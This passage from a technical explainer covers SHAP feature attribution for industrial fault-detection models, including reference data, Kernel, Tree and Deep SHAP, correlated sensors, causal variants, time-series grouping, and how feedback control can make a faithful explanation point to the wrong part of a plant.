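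Lundberg and Lee also state the theorem only "for a given simplified input mapping", which means that someone has already decided what the model receives when an input is absent. Once v(S) is fixed for every coalition, the theorem determines the division, but it does not determine how to define v(S). Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that every variant satisfies the same axioms for its own version of the game. An engineer therefore cannot use the theorem to choose between two SHAP explanations that define absence differently. The theorem does not guarantee a sensible ranking either. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an input irrelevant in a precise logical sense can outrank a relevant one.

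### Reference data

A fault classifier usually cannot run with an input left blank, so SHAP replaces the missing input with values from reference data, also called background data. The calculation above used a reactor with normal readings as its reference. Suppose the developer instead takes the reference data from a period when the temperature was already high but the pressure and coolant flow were normal. Switching temperature between "present" and "absent" then doesn't change the classifier's output, because the temperature is high either way.

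| Reference data | Base value | Temperature | Coolant flow | Pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Temperature already high | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Half from each period | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The model and the alarm are the same in every row, but the SHAP value for coolant flow ranges from 0.30 to 0.60 and the value for temperature from 0 to 0.40. The values differ because SHAP explains the score relative to the reference. Using a normal reactor as the reference explains why the score is higher than in normal running, while using a hot reactor explains why it has risen since the temperature was already high. An operator who took over during the hot period may well want the second explanation, but its zero for temperature could be misread as meaning that temperature does not matter, when cooling the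 reactor would bring the score down to 0.20.

The last row is the average of the two above it. Chen, Covert and colleagues note that an explanation with many reference rows is always the average of the explanations with one row each, as long as the replacement values do not depend on the readings of the inputs that are present. A reference that mixes start-ups, shutdowns and steady running may therefore produce an explanation that describes none of them well. For a batch reactor, the developer could keep a separate reference for each phase of the recipe and show the operator which one the software used.

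Using the whole training set is less risky than it might seem when faults are rare. Suppose again that each reactor input was abnormal in 5% of the training records, independently of the others. The LIME package gave coolant flow a weight of only 0.04 in this case, but SHAP gives it about 0.30, with 0.39 for temperature, just under 0.10 for pressure and a base value of 0.11. Rare abnormal readings barely change SHAP's values because SHAP keeps the alarm's own readings in every coalition where those inputs are present, however unusual those readings are in the records.

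Developers sometimes use a single reference row to save time. A row of zeros is a poor choice because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model with sex as an input. With a reference of zero, being male had an attribution of 0 when male was coded as 0 and −10 when it was coded as 1, though the models were equivalent. The same problem would arise with a valve whose open position could be coded as either 0 or 1. A row of averages avoids this problem but may describe a plant state that cannot occur, such as an on/off valve being half open.

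When SHAP uses a single reference row, any input value that matches that row gets an attribution of zero. This is a particular hazard in visual inspection. If the software replaces absent patches of an image with black, a black scorch mark on a circuit board can get zero attribution even though it caused the "defective" label. Sampling many reference rows reduces the problem. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider random rows safe if there are many of them, and suggest clustering the data first if only a few can be used.

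For a linear model, the reference data enter the formula directly. If f(x) = b + Σ w(j)·x(j), and replacement values do not depend on the inputs that are present, then:

base value = b + Σ w(j)·E[x(j)]

φ(j) = w(j)·(x(j) − E[x(j)])

E[x(j)] is the average of input j in the reference data. The 2017 paper gives the base value as b alone, which breaks local accuracy unless the average terms sum to zero. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the full version. Suppose a pump's failure score is 0.05 + 0.10 × vibration, the average vibration is 2 mm/s and the current reading is 6 mm/s. The score is 0.65, the base value is 0.25 and the attribution is 0.40. With b alone (0.05) as the base value, the total would be 0.45 instead of 0.65.

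In this linear case the attribution can safely be read as the effect of a change. If the vibration returned to its average, the score would fall by exactly 0.40.

### Kernel SHAP

Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about ten inputs, because each extra input doubles the number of coalitions. SHAP software therefore samples coalitions or exploits the model's structure.

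Kernel SHAP works with any model. It keeps LIME's weighted regression on present and absent inputs but replaces the kernel, drops the penalty for complexity and fills the gaps from reference data. The weight of a coalition depends only on its size:

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, making their weights infinite, so the software forces the fitted regression to match the model exactly for both. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the regression's coefficients are the Shapley values.

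The Shapley kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, whereas LIME's kernel favours copies close to the original. These coalitions show most directly what each input does alone and what it does when added to nearly all the others. With 20 inputs, a coalition of one has the same weight as a coalition of 19, and each weighs nearly 49,000 times as much as a coalition of ten. Lundberg and Lee's 2016 paper tested a decision tree with ten inputs and found that switching from LIME's kernel to the Shapley kernel reversed the direction of some estimated effects.

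For the reactor alarm, the regression must equal 0.10 when everything is normal and 0.90 when everything is abnormal, and it weights the six coalitions in between equally. The result is 0.10 + 0.40T + 0.10P + 0.30F, which is a poor guide to those six coalitions. When only the temperature is high, it gives 0.50, which is the alarm threshold, but the model gives 0.20. It is also off by 0.30 in three of the other five.

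The software carries out these steps for each explanation:

1. Draw coalitions at random, in proportion to their weights.
2. For each one, keep the readings of the inputs that are present and fill in the others from each reference row.
3. Run the model on all these combinations and average the outputs to get v(S).
4. Fit the regression, with the two end points fixed.

The second step makes Kernel SHAP slow. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 reference rows, one explanation needs about 200,000 runs of the model, 40 times LIME's default of 5,000. At a millisecond per run, that takes more than three minutes. Using fewer coalitions or reference rows reduces the time, as does treating related inputs, such as several time steps from the same sensor, as one player.

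Like LIME, Kernel SHAP can give different answers on different runs, though the answers converge to the Shapley values as the number of coalitions grows. Pairing each coalition with its opposite, in which the present and absent inputs are swapped, improves the method with little extra computation. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared sampling methods on tree models whose exact Shapley values they could compute. The paired version of Kernel SHAP converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 inputs. On a dataset with 280 inputs, methods that took more samples for the inputs whose contributions varied most did best. Some software stops sampling when the estimated variation falls below a threshold, but Chen, Covert and colleagues warn that the ranking of the inputs may still be unsettled then.

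The fixed end points can also give false reassurance, because the attributions add up to the prediction even when the software has sampled too few coalitions to estimate any single attribution well. An engineer who confirms the total still doesn't know whether it has been divided correctly among the features.

### TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP

Many industrial classifiers are random forests or gradient-boosted trees, which have a much faster method, TreeSHAP. A decision tree has only one output per leaf, so TreeSHAP can work out how each leaf contributes without running the model on every coalition. It handles each tree separately and adds the results. Its two versions treat absent inputs differently.

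Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values relative to reference rows that the developer supplies. Its running time is proportional to the size of the trees and the number of reference rows.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP instead uses the counts of training examples stored in the trees. When a tree splits on an absent input, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. If the temperature was normal in 95% of the examples at that split, the normal branch gets 95% of the weight. For a tree with L leaves and depth H, computing time grows with L·H² and does not depend on the amount of reference data. But the training data are the reference, so an engineer who wants to compare an alarm with yesterday's normal operation has to use the interventional version.

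Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend tree models for tabular data partly because these models are easy to explain. They call the interventional version of SHAP for tree models "fairly remarkable" because it has no approximation error or random variation. This is a practical reason to prefer a forest to a neural network of similar accuracy when an operator must answer an alarm in minutes.

Deep SHAP explains neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares each unit in the network with its value for a reference input and passes the difference back, layer by layer, from the output to the inputs. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for small components of the network and converts each into a multiplier, which is the attribution per unit of change from the reference. It then multiplies these along the paths through the network and averages over the reference rows. The computation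 required is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of reference rows, far less than Kernel SHAP needs.

Deep SHAP only approximates the Shapley values because the multiplication treats the network's components as if they were linear. More computing time does not remove this error. An engineer also cannot detect it by checking the sum of the attributions, because DeepLIFT's rules preserve the total at every layer.

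| Method | Models | What it computes | Main cost | Varies between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Any | Estimate that improves with more coalitions | Coalitions × reference rows, each a run of the model | Yes |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Trees and forests | Exact values for the chosen reference rows | Size of the trees × reference rows | No |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Trees and forests | Approximation based on training counts | Leaves × depth² | No |
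| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | Approximation based on reference rows | Size of the network × reference rows | No |

The last column applies to reference rows that stay the same. If the software draws new rows for each explanation, the explanations from every method except path-dependent TreeSHAP can vary.

Another option is to train a second network that takes an input and outputs its attributions in a single step, as FastSHAP does. Nearly all of the computing then happens before the plant starts using the model, which would suit a control room. However, the attributions are the second network's predictions and can be wrong.

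### Two thermocouples

The replacement values described so far for absent inputs do not depend on the readings of the inputs that are present. This causes problems when inputs are correlated, as most sensor readings in a plant are.

Suppose a reactor has two thermocouples, A and B, that always give the same reading, and a new alarm model uses only A. The model's score is 0.10 when A is normal and 0.90 when A is high. Both readings are now high, and the developer computes SHAP values for both sensors. High temperatures are so rare in the reference data that the base value rounds to 0.10.

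One approach replaces absent inputs independently of the rest. If only B is present, the software draws a value for A from the reference data. That value is almost always normal, so the score stays at 0.10. The other approach conditions on the inputs that are present. Because B reads high and the sensors always agree, A must be high too, so the expected score is 0.90.

| Sensors present | Score with independent replacement | Score with conditioning |
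|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attribution of A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Attribution of B | 0 | 0.40 |

Independent replacement produces marginal, or interventional, Shapley values, and conditioning produces conditional, or observational, ones. Independent replacement ignores only the relationships between the present and the absent inputs. The absent inputs keep their relationships with one another, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out. Software that takes whole rows from the reference data creates fewer impossible combinations than the LIME package, which draws every column separately.

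Path-dependent TreeSHAP would assign thermocouple B an attribution of zero here, even though the method is often classed as conditional. If a tree splits only on thermocouple A, knowing B's value doesn't change the calculation.

### The dispute over correlated inputs

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defines SHAP by conditioning but, because this is difficult to calculate, approximates it by assuming that the inputs are independent. Researchers have since disagreed over whether the definition or the approximation is right.

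Aas and colleagues defend defining v(S) as the conditional expectation. They want v(S) to be the best estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the readings in S, and the conditional expectation is the estimate with the smallest average squared error. Someone who knows that thermocouple B is high would predict a high score, so on this view B deserves credit. Aas and colleagues warn that assuming that the inputs are independent can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model, and they extended Kernel SHAP to estimate how the absent inputs depend on the present ones.

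Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and that attempts to improve on it, including the one by Aas and colleagues, are mistaken. They distinguish a property of the real object from the number that someone feeds into the algorithm. An explanation of the algorithm should show what happens when that number changes and the others stay fixed. In the reactor, the two thermocouples respond to the same heat, but typing a different value for B into the computer would not change the alarm score. In the paper's own example, which has the same structure, conditioning gives credit to an input that the model ignores.

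Both sides offer numerical evidence, but it settles less than it appears to because each test assumes the definition its authors favour. Janzing and colleagues explained linear models with simulated data and with smartphone sensor data, and found smaller errors with independent replacement. They measured error against w(j)·(x(j) − E[x(j)]), which is what independent replacement computes for a linear model. Aas and colleagues found that their method came closer to the true Shapley values, but they defined the true values as the conditional ones.

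In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) advise against using Shapley values outside narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning. They argue that treating a model as a game introduces mathematical properties that people would not expect of an explanation, and that the results do not suit the purposes people want explanations for.

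Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each approach is right for a different purpose. To explain a particular model, they recommend independent replacement, which they tested on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement. This result is close to guaranteed, because for a linear model that ranking is based on how much setting each input to its average changes the output.

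They prefer conditioning when the purpose is to learn about the world. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model tended to use only one gene from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40. Switching to a form of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs also helped, because independent replacement then reflected the correlations better without any need to estimate conditional distributions.

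An operator facing an alarm in a plant has the first purpose. A maintenance engineer searching old records for signs that precede pump failures has the second, and may not care which sensors the model used.

Independent replacement is also preferable for alarms because it shows which sensor a model relies on. Suppose another model reads only thermocouple B. As long as the sensors agree, the two models give the same score, and conditioning gives them the same explanation. Independent replacement gives all the credit to A for the first model and to B for the second. Records from normal operation would not reveal this difference, but it matters when a thermocouple drifts or breaks. If A fails, only the model that reads A gives a false score, so the engineer needs to know which sensor the model reads.

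Conditioning also requires estimating how the absent inputs behave given each combination of present ones. This is harder to do well for dangerous alarms, where it matters most. Such an alarm may have few or no similar records, so the estimate would depend heavily on assumptions about the data, such as a bell-shaped distribution. Independent replacement instead runs the model on combinations such as A high and B normal. If the model uses both sensors but they never disagreed in its training data, its score for such a combination may be arbitrary.

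As a partial solution, Aas and colleagues propose reporting one number for a group of dependent inputs. The two thermocouples together get 0.80 under either approach. The engineer can tell from this that the alarm depends on temperature, and can look up separately which sensor the model reads.

### Causal versions

Neither approach represents which inputs cause which, although operators tend to think causally. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) bases the replacement values on known causes. When an input is present, the software works out how its reading would affect the inputs downstream of it. An earlier proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, keeps only the orders in which causes join before their effects.

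Suppose that in the original reactor alarm, low coolant flow always makes the temperature high and nothing else does. Abnormal readings are rare enough that the base value rounds to 0.10, and pressure gets a SHAP value of 0.10 in every version.

| How the software treats temperature and flow | Temperature | Coolant flow |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Conditioning | 0.35 | 0.35 |
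| Causal | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Causal, with causes always joining first | 0 | 0.70 |

The causal versions give coolant flow nearly all of the credit because losing the coolant also explains the high temperature. An operator would probably find this answer the most natural, but it depends on an assumption about the plant as well as on the model. If the temperature rose for another reason, such as an unexpected reaction, the explanation would still attribute the rise to the coolant because the developer had assumed that nothing else could cause it.

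Chen, Covert and colleagues consider causal versions of SHAP impractical for most uses because the causes are rarely known. A plant may be a partial exception, since its engineers know the piping and control loops, though they may not know every reaction that can occur in the vessel.

Neither approach has replaced the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both kinds of Shapley value for models trained on US census data and compares them. Chen, Covert and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a SHAP analysis to report how the software replaced absent inputs, which reference data it used and how it estimated the values, with evidence of convergence if it drew random samples. Without this record, an engineer who sees 0.40 beside each thermocouple cannot tell whether the model uses both or only one.

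## Explaining predictions made from sensor histories

The reactor alarm receives three readings taken at one moment. Many models that monitor a plant instead receive a time window, a stretch of past readings from every sensor. If 20 sensors each record one reading a minute, a one-hour window contains 60 × 20 = 1,200 readings. In their standard form, LIME and SHAP treat each reading as a separate input.

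### Why single readings make poor inputs

With 1,200 inputs, the number of coalitions has 362 digits, so SHAP can sample only a tiny fraction of them. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) reports that the SHAP library by default draws twice as many coalitions as there are inputs, plus 2,048. That is 4,448 here, fewer than four for each attribution. Even with that few samples, one explanation would take more than seven minutes, given 100 reference windows and a millisecond per run of the model.

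Replacing single readings also creates histories that the plant could not produce. Suppose a reactor has been warming by 1°C a minute, and the software replaces one reading with 120°C, a reading from a normal day. The altered copy has readings of 178°C, 120°C and 180°C in successive minutes. A vessel full of liquid cannot cool and reheat that fast, so the training data will not contain such a jump, except perhaps where a sensor failed. The model's score for the copy may therefore have little to do with how hot the reactor is.

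Neighbouring readings are often redundant as well. Suppose an alarm sounds when any of ten temperature readings is high, and all ten are. As with the two redundant sensors, a method that removes one reading at a time assigns zero importance to every reading. LIME removes several at once, but if it switches off each reading with a probability of one half, all ten are off in only about one sample in 1,000. About five of 5,000 samples would therefore show that the temperature matters at all.

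Shapley values avoid this failure. By symmetry, each of the ten readings gets a tenth of the total. If the score has risen from 0.10 to 0.90, each reading gets 0.08. No single entry in the list looks important, even though the temperature is entirely responsible for the alarm.

An operator learns little from the attribution for a single reading, even if it is accurate. In *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025) studied machines that crimp metal terminals onto wires and record the force as a curve of 500 points. In their example of a standard SHAP chart, the nine highest-ranked points each had an attribution between 0.01 and 0.02, while the other 491 had a combined attribution of 0.66. A slow climb, a vibration at a certain frequency or a delay between two sensors would mean more to an operator than point 253 of a curve,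 but none of these patterns is an input that the software can switch off.

### Grouping by sensor, time or process stage

One remedy is to treat a group of readings as a single player, so that they are present or absent together. The Shapley formula stays the same, with groups in place of inputs. Grouping the 1,200 readings by sensor leaves 20 players and 2^20 coalitions, about a million. With 100 reference windows and a millisecond per run, an exact calculation would take 29 hours, so the software still has to sample coalitions. Grouping the readings by time instead, into six ten-minute blocks, leaves 64 coalitions, and an exact calculation would take about six seconds.

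Each way of grouping assumes that the details inside a group do not matter to the reader, and each still produces some unrealistic inputs:

| One player is | Detail it hides | Unrealistic inputs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor's whole history | When the important readings occurred | A rising temperature beside a coolant record from a quiet day |
| All sensors during one block of time | Which sensor mattered | Sudden jumps at the edges of the block |
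| All sensors in one process stage | Which sensor in the stage mattered, and when | An outflow from one stage that does not match the inflow to the next |

Opposing effects within a group can also cancel out. If an old vibration peak raises a pump's failure score by 0.30 and the quiet readings since then lower it by 0.30, the vibration sensor gets an attribution of zero, the same as a sensor the model doesn't use. One number per sensor also doesn't show which combinations mattered. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) criticises LIME and SHAP for missing the interactions between sensors and actuators, such as pumps and valves, and proposes a method that models these interactions directly.

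Another approach is to calculate an attribution for every reading and then add up the attributions for each sensor, which can give a very different result. Suppose the reactor alarm now sets T to 1 if any of the last ten temperature readings is high, and all ten are high. The alarm still uses one reading for pressure and one for coolant flow, and the reference is a normal reactor.

| Method | Temperature | Coolant flow | Pressure |
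|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions for single readings, then added up | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| One player per sensor | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When the calculation adds every reading separately, it credits coolant flow with the joint effect of 0.60 whenever flow is added after at least one temperature reading, which happens in 10 out of 11 random orders. Flow gets most of the credit only because the model has a single reading for it. If the plant logged the temperature twice as often, the sum for temperature would fall to 0.13, even though the reactor and the alarm were unchanged. Grouping the readings by sensor before the calculation is better for an operator comparing sensors.

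Franco de la Peña and colleagues built this kind of grouping into their method, ShaTS, and tested it on records from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. The plant has six process stages, and the records contain readings from its 51 sensors and actuators, taken every second for 11 days. The last four days include 36 attacks that had physical effects.

The model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. It received ten-second windows with 690 inputs and detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. For each detected attack, Franco de la Peña and colleagues ranked the components by their average share of the attribution and checked whether the attacked component came first. They compared ShaTS with Kernel SHAP, whose attributions they added up afterwards.

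| Result | ShaTS | Kernel SHAP, added up |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked sensor or actuator ranked first | 14 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Attacked process stage ranked first | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Share for sensor AIT504 when it was the target | 91.7% | 17.8% |

Grouping by time also worked. As one attack ended, the attribution moved to the oldest readings in the window. In the last window the model flagged, only the oldest second contributed noticeably.

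Sampling noise may account for part of the difference in the table. ShaTS used 880 coalitions to estimate each of its 44 component values, while Kernel SHAP used 3,428 coalitions for all 690 inputs. The paper does not report whether Kernel SHAP ranked the components better with more coalitions. The model may also have had an easier task than it would in service, because the training and test data came from the same 1,000-second stretches of the record. It could have trained on the earlier part of an attack and been tested on a later part.

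ShaTS has a clearer advantage in speed. The plant records new readings every second, so Franco de la Peña and colleagues considered any method that took more than a second per window unsuitable for live use. Kernel SHAP soon exceeded this limit as they lengthened the windows from two seconds to 60. The time for ShaTS hardly changed, because it calculates 44 values however long the window is.

### Cutting the window into segments

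Blocks of a fixed length can cut an event in half, so several methods adapt the boundaries to the data. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. WindowSHAP groups neighbouring readings into time windows of fixed or variable length, which reduces the computation and the variation in the results. LIMESegment and TS-MULE apply LIME to segments. LIMESegment finds the boundaries from the shape and statistics of the signal. TS-MULE offers several procedures, including one that finds stretches resembling other parts of the series and one that converts the series into a string of symbols.

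All these segment boundaries come from the signal rather than the model. If a pump's vibration looks uniform for an hour, the software treats the hour as one segment, even when the model relies on only the last five minutes. The explanation would then spread credit for the prediction over the whole hour.

TimeSHAP adapts Kernel SHAP to models that process sequences, and can produce attributions for sensors, time steps or single readings. To save computation, it groups the older part of the sequence into a single unit and explains only the recent part in detail. This assumes that recent events matter most, which is reasonable for a sudden loss of coolant but riskier for a batch reactor where someone added the wrong quantity of an ingredient three hours ago.

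Sahatova and colleagues work with a different kind of sequence, the logs of business processes such as loan applications. They object that segmentation methods made for sensor data can split a coherent stage or merge unrelated ones. Their method uses past logs to estimate how often each activity follows another, then splits a case where the sequence departs from the usual pattern. They did not test it on plant data, but a batch plant's log of recipe steps has a similar form.

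If engineers already know the phases of a process, the software does not need to find them. Crimping has four phases, in which the tool centres the terminal, rolls its flanks around the wire, compresses the connection and springs back. Hofmann and colleagues recorded 1,617 crimps, including some with missing wire strands and some with insulation caught in the connection. They trained a random forest to recognise the two faults, and it classified 95.9% of the test curves correctly. The software then computed SHAP values for all 500 points on each curve, averaged them within each phase and coloured the curve by those averages.

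Averaging the attributions within each phase favours short phases more than summing them does. For missing strands, the mean attribution per point was 0.00196 during rolling in and 0.00168 during compression, so rolling in appears more important. But compression has 195 points and rolling in only 75, so the summed attributions are about 0.33 for compression and 0.15 for rolling in, which reverses the order. The choice between a sum and an average can therefore change which part of the process an operator checks.

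Two other pieces of evidence favour compression. Hofmann and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the curve removed or overwritten. Losing the compression phase reduced accuracy to 86.1%, while losing any other single phase reduced it by little more than one percentage point. These results show how much information about the faults each phase contains, but the original model may use that information differently. The researchers also asked two process experts to rate the phases from 0 to 3 for each fault. For missing strands, both gave compression a 3, while one gave rolling in a 0 and the other gave it a 1.

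For trapped insulation, the software matched the experts less closely than the paper suggests. Both experts considered rolling in important, rating it 3 and 2, and both rated springback 0. But in the example display, the software emphasised compression most, then springback, and centring slightly. Hofmann and colleagues still describe the two as agreeing overall, partly because the effects of insulation can appear in either of the two middle phases. The experts rated the curves, not the coloured display, so the study does not show whether the colours help anyone find a fault.

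### Switching off a trend or a peak

Segments still describe where something happened rather than what happened. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) instead makes properties of the signal the players. The software splits a signal into components that a person can recognise, then computes SHAP values for those components. Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, used this decomposition:

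signal = levels + peaks + scale × (slow variation + fast variation)

The levels are the average values between abrupt changes, and the peaks are outliers. The scale is the size of the remaining fluctuations, which the software divides into slow and fast variation. Five components have only 32 coalitions, so there is no need to sample them. To treat a component as absent, the software replaces it with the same component from another recording. Setting it to zero would be unrealistic, since a real signal always has some fast variation.

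The explanation depends on how the software divides the signal. It extracts the components in a fixed order, starting with the levels. If it treats a sudden drop as a change of level, the drop cannot also count as a peak. An engineer who considers it a peak would misunderstand the explanation, even if the SHAP calculation is exact. These five components also describe a single signal, so the software still cannot switch off a delay between two sensors.

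Jutte and Odyurt used the method to improve a model. Their test system was a single-board computer that recognised objects in images, a stand-in for industrial equipment with repeated work cycles. They used a neural network to distinguish normal operation from a faulty fan or an inadequate voltage supply, based on the computer's electrical current. With windows of 100 readings, it was right 83.78% of the time.

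The SHAP values showed that the network relied most on the levels. Errors tended to occur where the attribution for levels fell, and many of them involved current levels that occur both in normal operation and with a faulty fan. Jutte and Odyurt reasoned that a longer window would more often contain several levels, which would make the two conditions easier to tell apart. Accuracy rose to 87.9% with a window of 200 readings and 92.3% with 400, and the attributions for levels varied less.

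The explanation gave the developers a specific reason to try longer windows, and the result was consistent with it. However, longer windows provide more information in any case, so a developer trying several lengths might have made the same improvement without SHAP. The study did not compare the two approaches. As with the newsgroup classifier, the evidence is about developing models rather than responding to alarms.

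Another way to make attributions readable is to convert them into rules. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) turn LIME and SHAP values into rules about ranges and draw them on the original signal. For example, a rule might be that the model predicts a fault if the temperature stays between 205°C and 212°C from minute 40 to minute 45. An operator can check this against the plant's usual behaviour more easily than a column of attributions. But the software chooses these intervals from the attributions, so a poor attribution can lead to a clear rule about the wrong part of the signal.

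### Two attribution methods on a simulated chemical plant

Much of the research on industrial fault detection uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper, which removes unreacted material from the product. The simulation provides 41 measurements, 12 adjustable settings and 20 possible faults.

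In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) used SHAP and integrated gradients to explain an LSTM's classifications of these faults. Integrated gradients changes the inputs in small steps from baseline values to their actual values, and adds up how strongly the model's score responds to each input along the way. For each fault, the researchers averaged the attributions over the first 100 samples after it began.

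The two methods usually picked out the same inputs. Fault 11 is a disturbance in the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system. Both methods gave the highest scores to the reactor's temperature and the cooling-water flow, with the cooling water's outlet temperature third. They disagreed about fault 8, a random variation in the composition of one of the feeds, although the LSTM recognised both faults with 99% accuracy. These are the normalised scores for fault 8:

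| Input | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling-water outlet temperature | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Reactor cooling-water flow | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Compressor work | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling-water outlet temperature | −0.24 | 2.28 |
| Stripper temperature | 0.27 | −3.19 |

Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be more informative here, because compressor work and the separator's cooling-water temperature moved further from their normal values than the inputs that integrated gradients favoured. They expect the largest deviations near the root cause, since the control system absorbs deviations further away. They do not discuss SHAP's score of −3.19 for stripper temperature, which is larger in magnitude than its second-highest positive score. The model also received analyses of the reactor feed's composition, which are arguably closer to the cause than anything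 in the table, but neither method scored them highly.

The size of a sensor reading's deviation from normal is evidence about the plant, not the model, because a reading can deviate widely without affecting the LSTM's score. To find out which method describes the LSTM better, the researchers would have to change the inputs each method ranks highly and measure how the score responds, but the paper reports no such test.

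Other studies have favoured integrated gradients. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) compares it with SHAP and LIME on faults in a building's ventilation equipment and on anomalies in aircraft flight data. Integrated gradients had significantly lower errors on both datasets when measured against human labels of which inputs were responsible. These labels also describe the equipment rather than the model, so the study doesn't settle which method is more faithful to the model.

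When integrated gradients uses a baseline of zero for a time window, every intermediate step shrinks the whole history by the same proportion. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, point out that this keeps the pattern over time intact, so the calculation never tests the effect of breaking it. The shrunken histories may also be unlike anything in the training data. Their method leaves some segments at their actual values while shrinking the others. The resulting inputs are more realistic and show some of the effects of breaking a pattern, though the result again depends on the choice of segment lengths.

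### When the controller moves the symptom

An explanation can describe the model correctly and still direct the operator to the wrong part of the plant. Feedback control makes this likely, because a controller keeps one measurement normal by changing something else. Fault 4 in the Tennessee Eastman process is a sudden change in the temperature of the water that cools the reactor. If the water arrives warmer than usual, the following happens:

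1. The water removes less heat, and the reactor's temperature starts to rise above its normal 120.4°C.
2. The temperature controller opens the cooling-water valve.
3. The extra water brings the reactor back to its normal temperature.
4. The flow remains high for as long as the water is too warm.

No sensor measures the temperature of the incoming cooling water, so the root cause is not among the model's inputs. Once the controller has compensated, a time window contains a normal reactor temperature and an unusual cooling-water flow. A model that detects the fault from this window may depend mainly on the flow, in which case a faithful explanation will rank the flow first. *Root-KGD* (2024), a study of methods for finding root causes, also treats the flow as the correct answer among the measured variables.

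The high flow is the controller's correct response to the fault. If an operator mistook it for the fault and closed the valve to restore the usual flow, the reactor would heat up. Acting on the explanation would then have made the situation more dangerous, even though the model had correctly detected a fault and the explanation was true of the model.

The top-ranked inputs can also change as the controller responds. In the first minutes of fault 4, the reactor's temperature is abnormal, but later only the flow may be. For fault 5, a similar change in the condenser's cooling water, *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) reports that the disturbance begins at sample 161 and that control recovers fully after sample 350, about nine and a half hours later at three minutes per sample. An average over many samples, like the one Gravanis and colleagues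 used, can mix the original disturbance with the controller's response.

Different faults can produce the same list of important sensors. Gravanis and colleagues found that the reactor's temperature, its cooling-water outlet temperature and its cooling-water flow dominated the explanations for faults that affect the reactor directly. *ABIGX* (2023) uses these three variables as the correct answer for fault 14, a sticking cooling-water valve. A maintenance engineer would inspect the valve for fault 14 but the water supply for fault 11. The engineer could not choose between them from the list of sensors alone, though the classifier's label may distinguish the two faults.

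Different causes can produce nearly identical sensor readings. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) compares simulations of a plant losing one of its feeds and of an attack on the valve that controls that feed. In both simulations, the plant shuts down after 17 hours and 43 minutes because the liquid level in the stripper is too low. An explanation of an alarm shortly before the shutdown could reasonably list the stripper level, even though the problem began at the feed.

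The water-treatment tests include a similar case, but without a hidden cause. One attack targeted a valve in the raw-water stage. ShaTS gave 31.4% of the attribution to the tank's level and 13.8% to a flow meter, and the valve was not among the top three. Franco de la Peña and colleagues score this as a failure to identify the attacked component. But if the model detected the attack from a change in the water level, naming the level was a faithful explanation.

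To trace symptoms to their causes, some researchers combine SHAP with causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025) use SHAP to select the most influential Tennessee Eastman variables, then apply five algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. They report that as few as ten of the 52 variables can match or exceed the performance of the full set, and that the graphs closely match the SHAP results on the importance of the cooling and separation systems.

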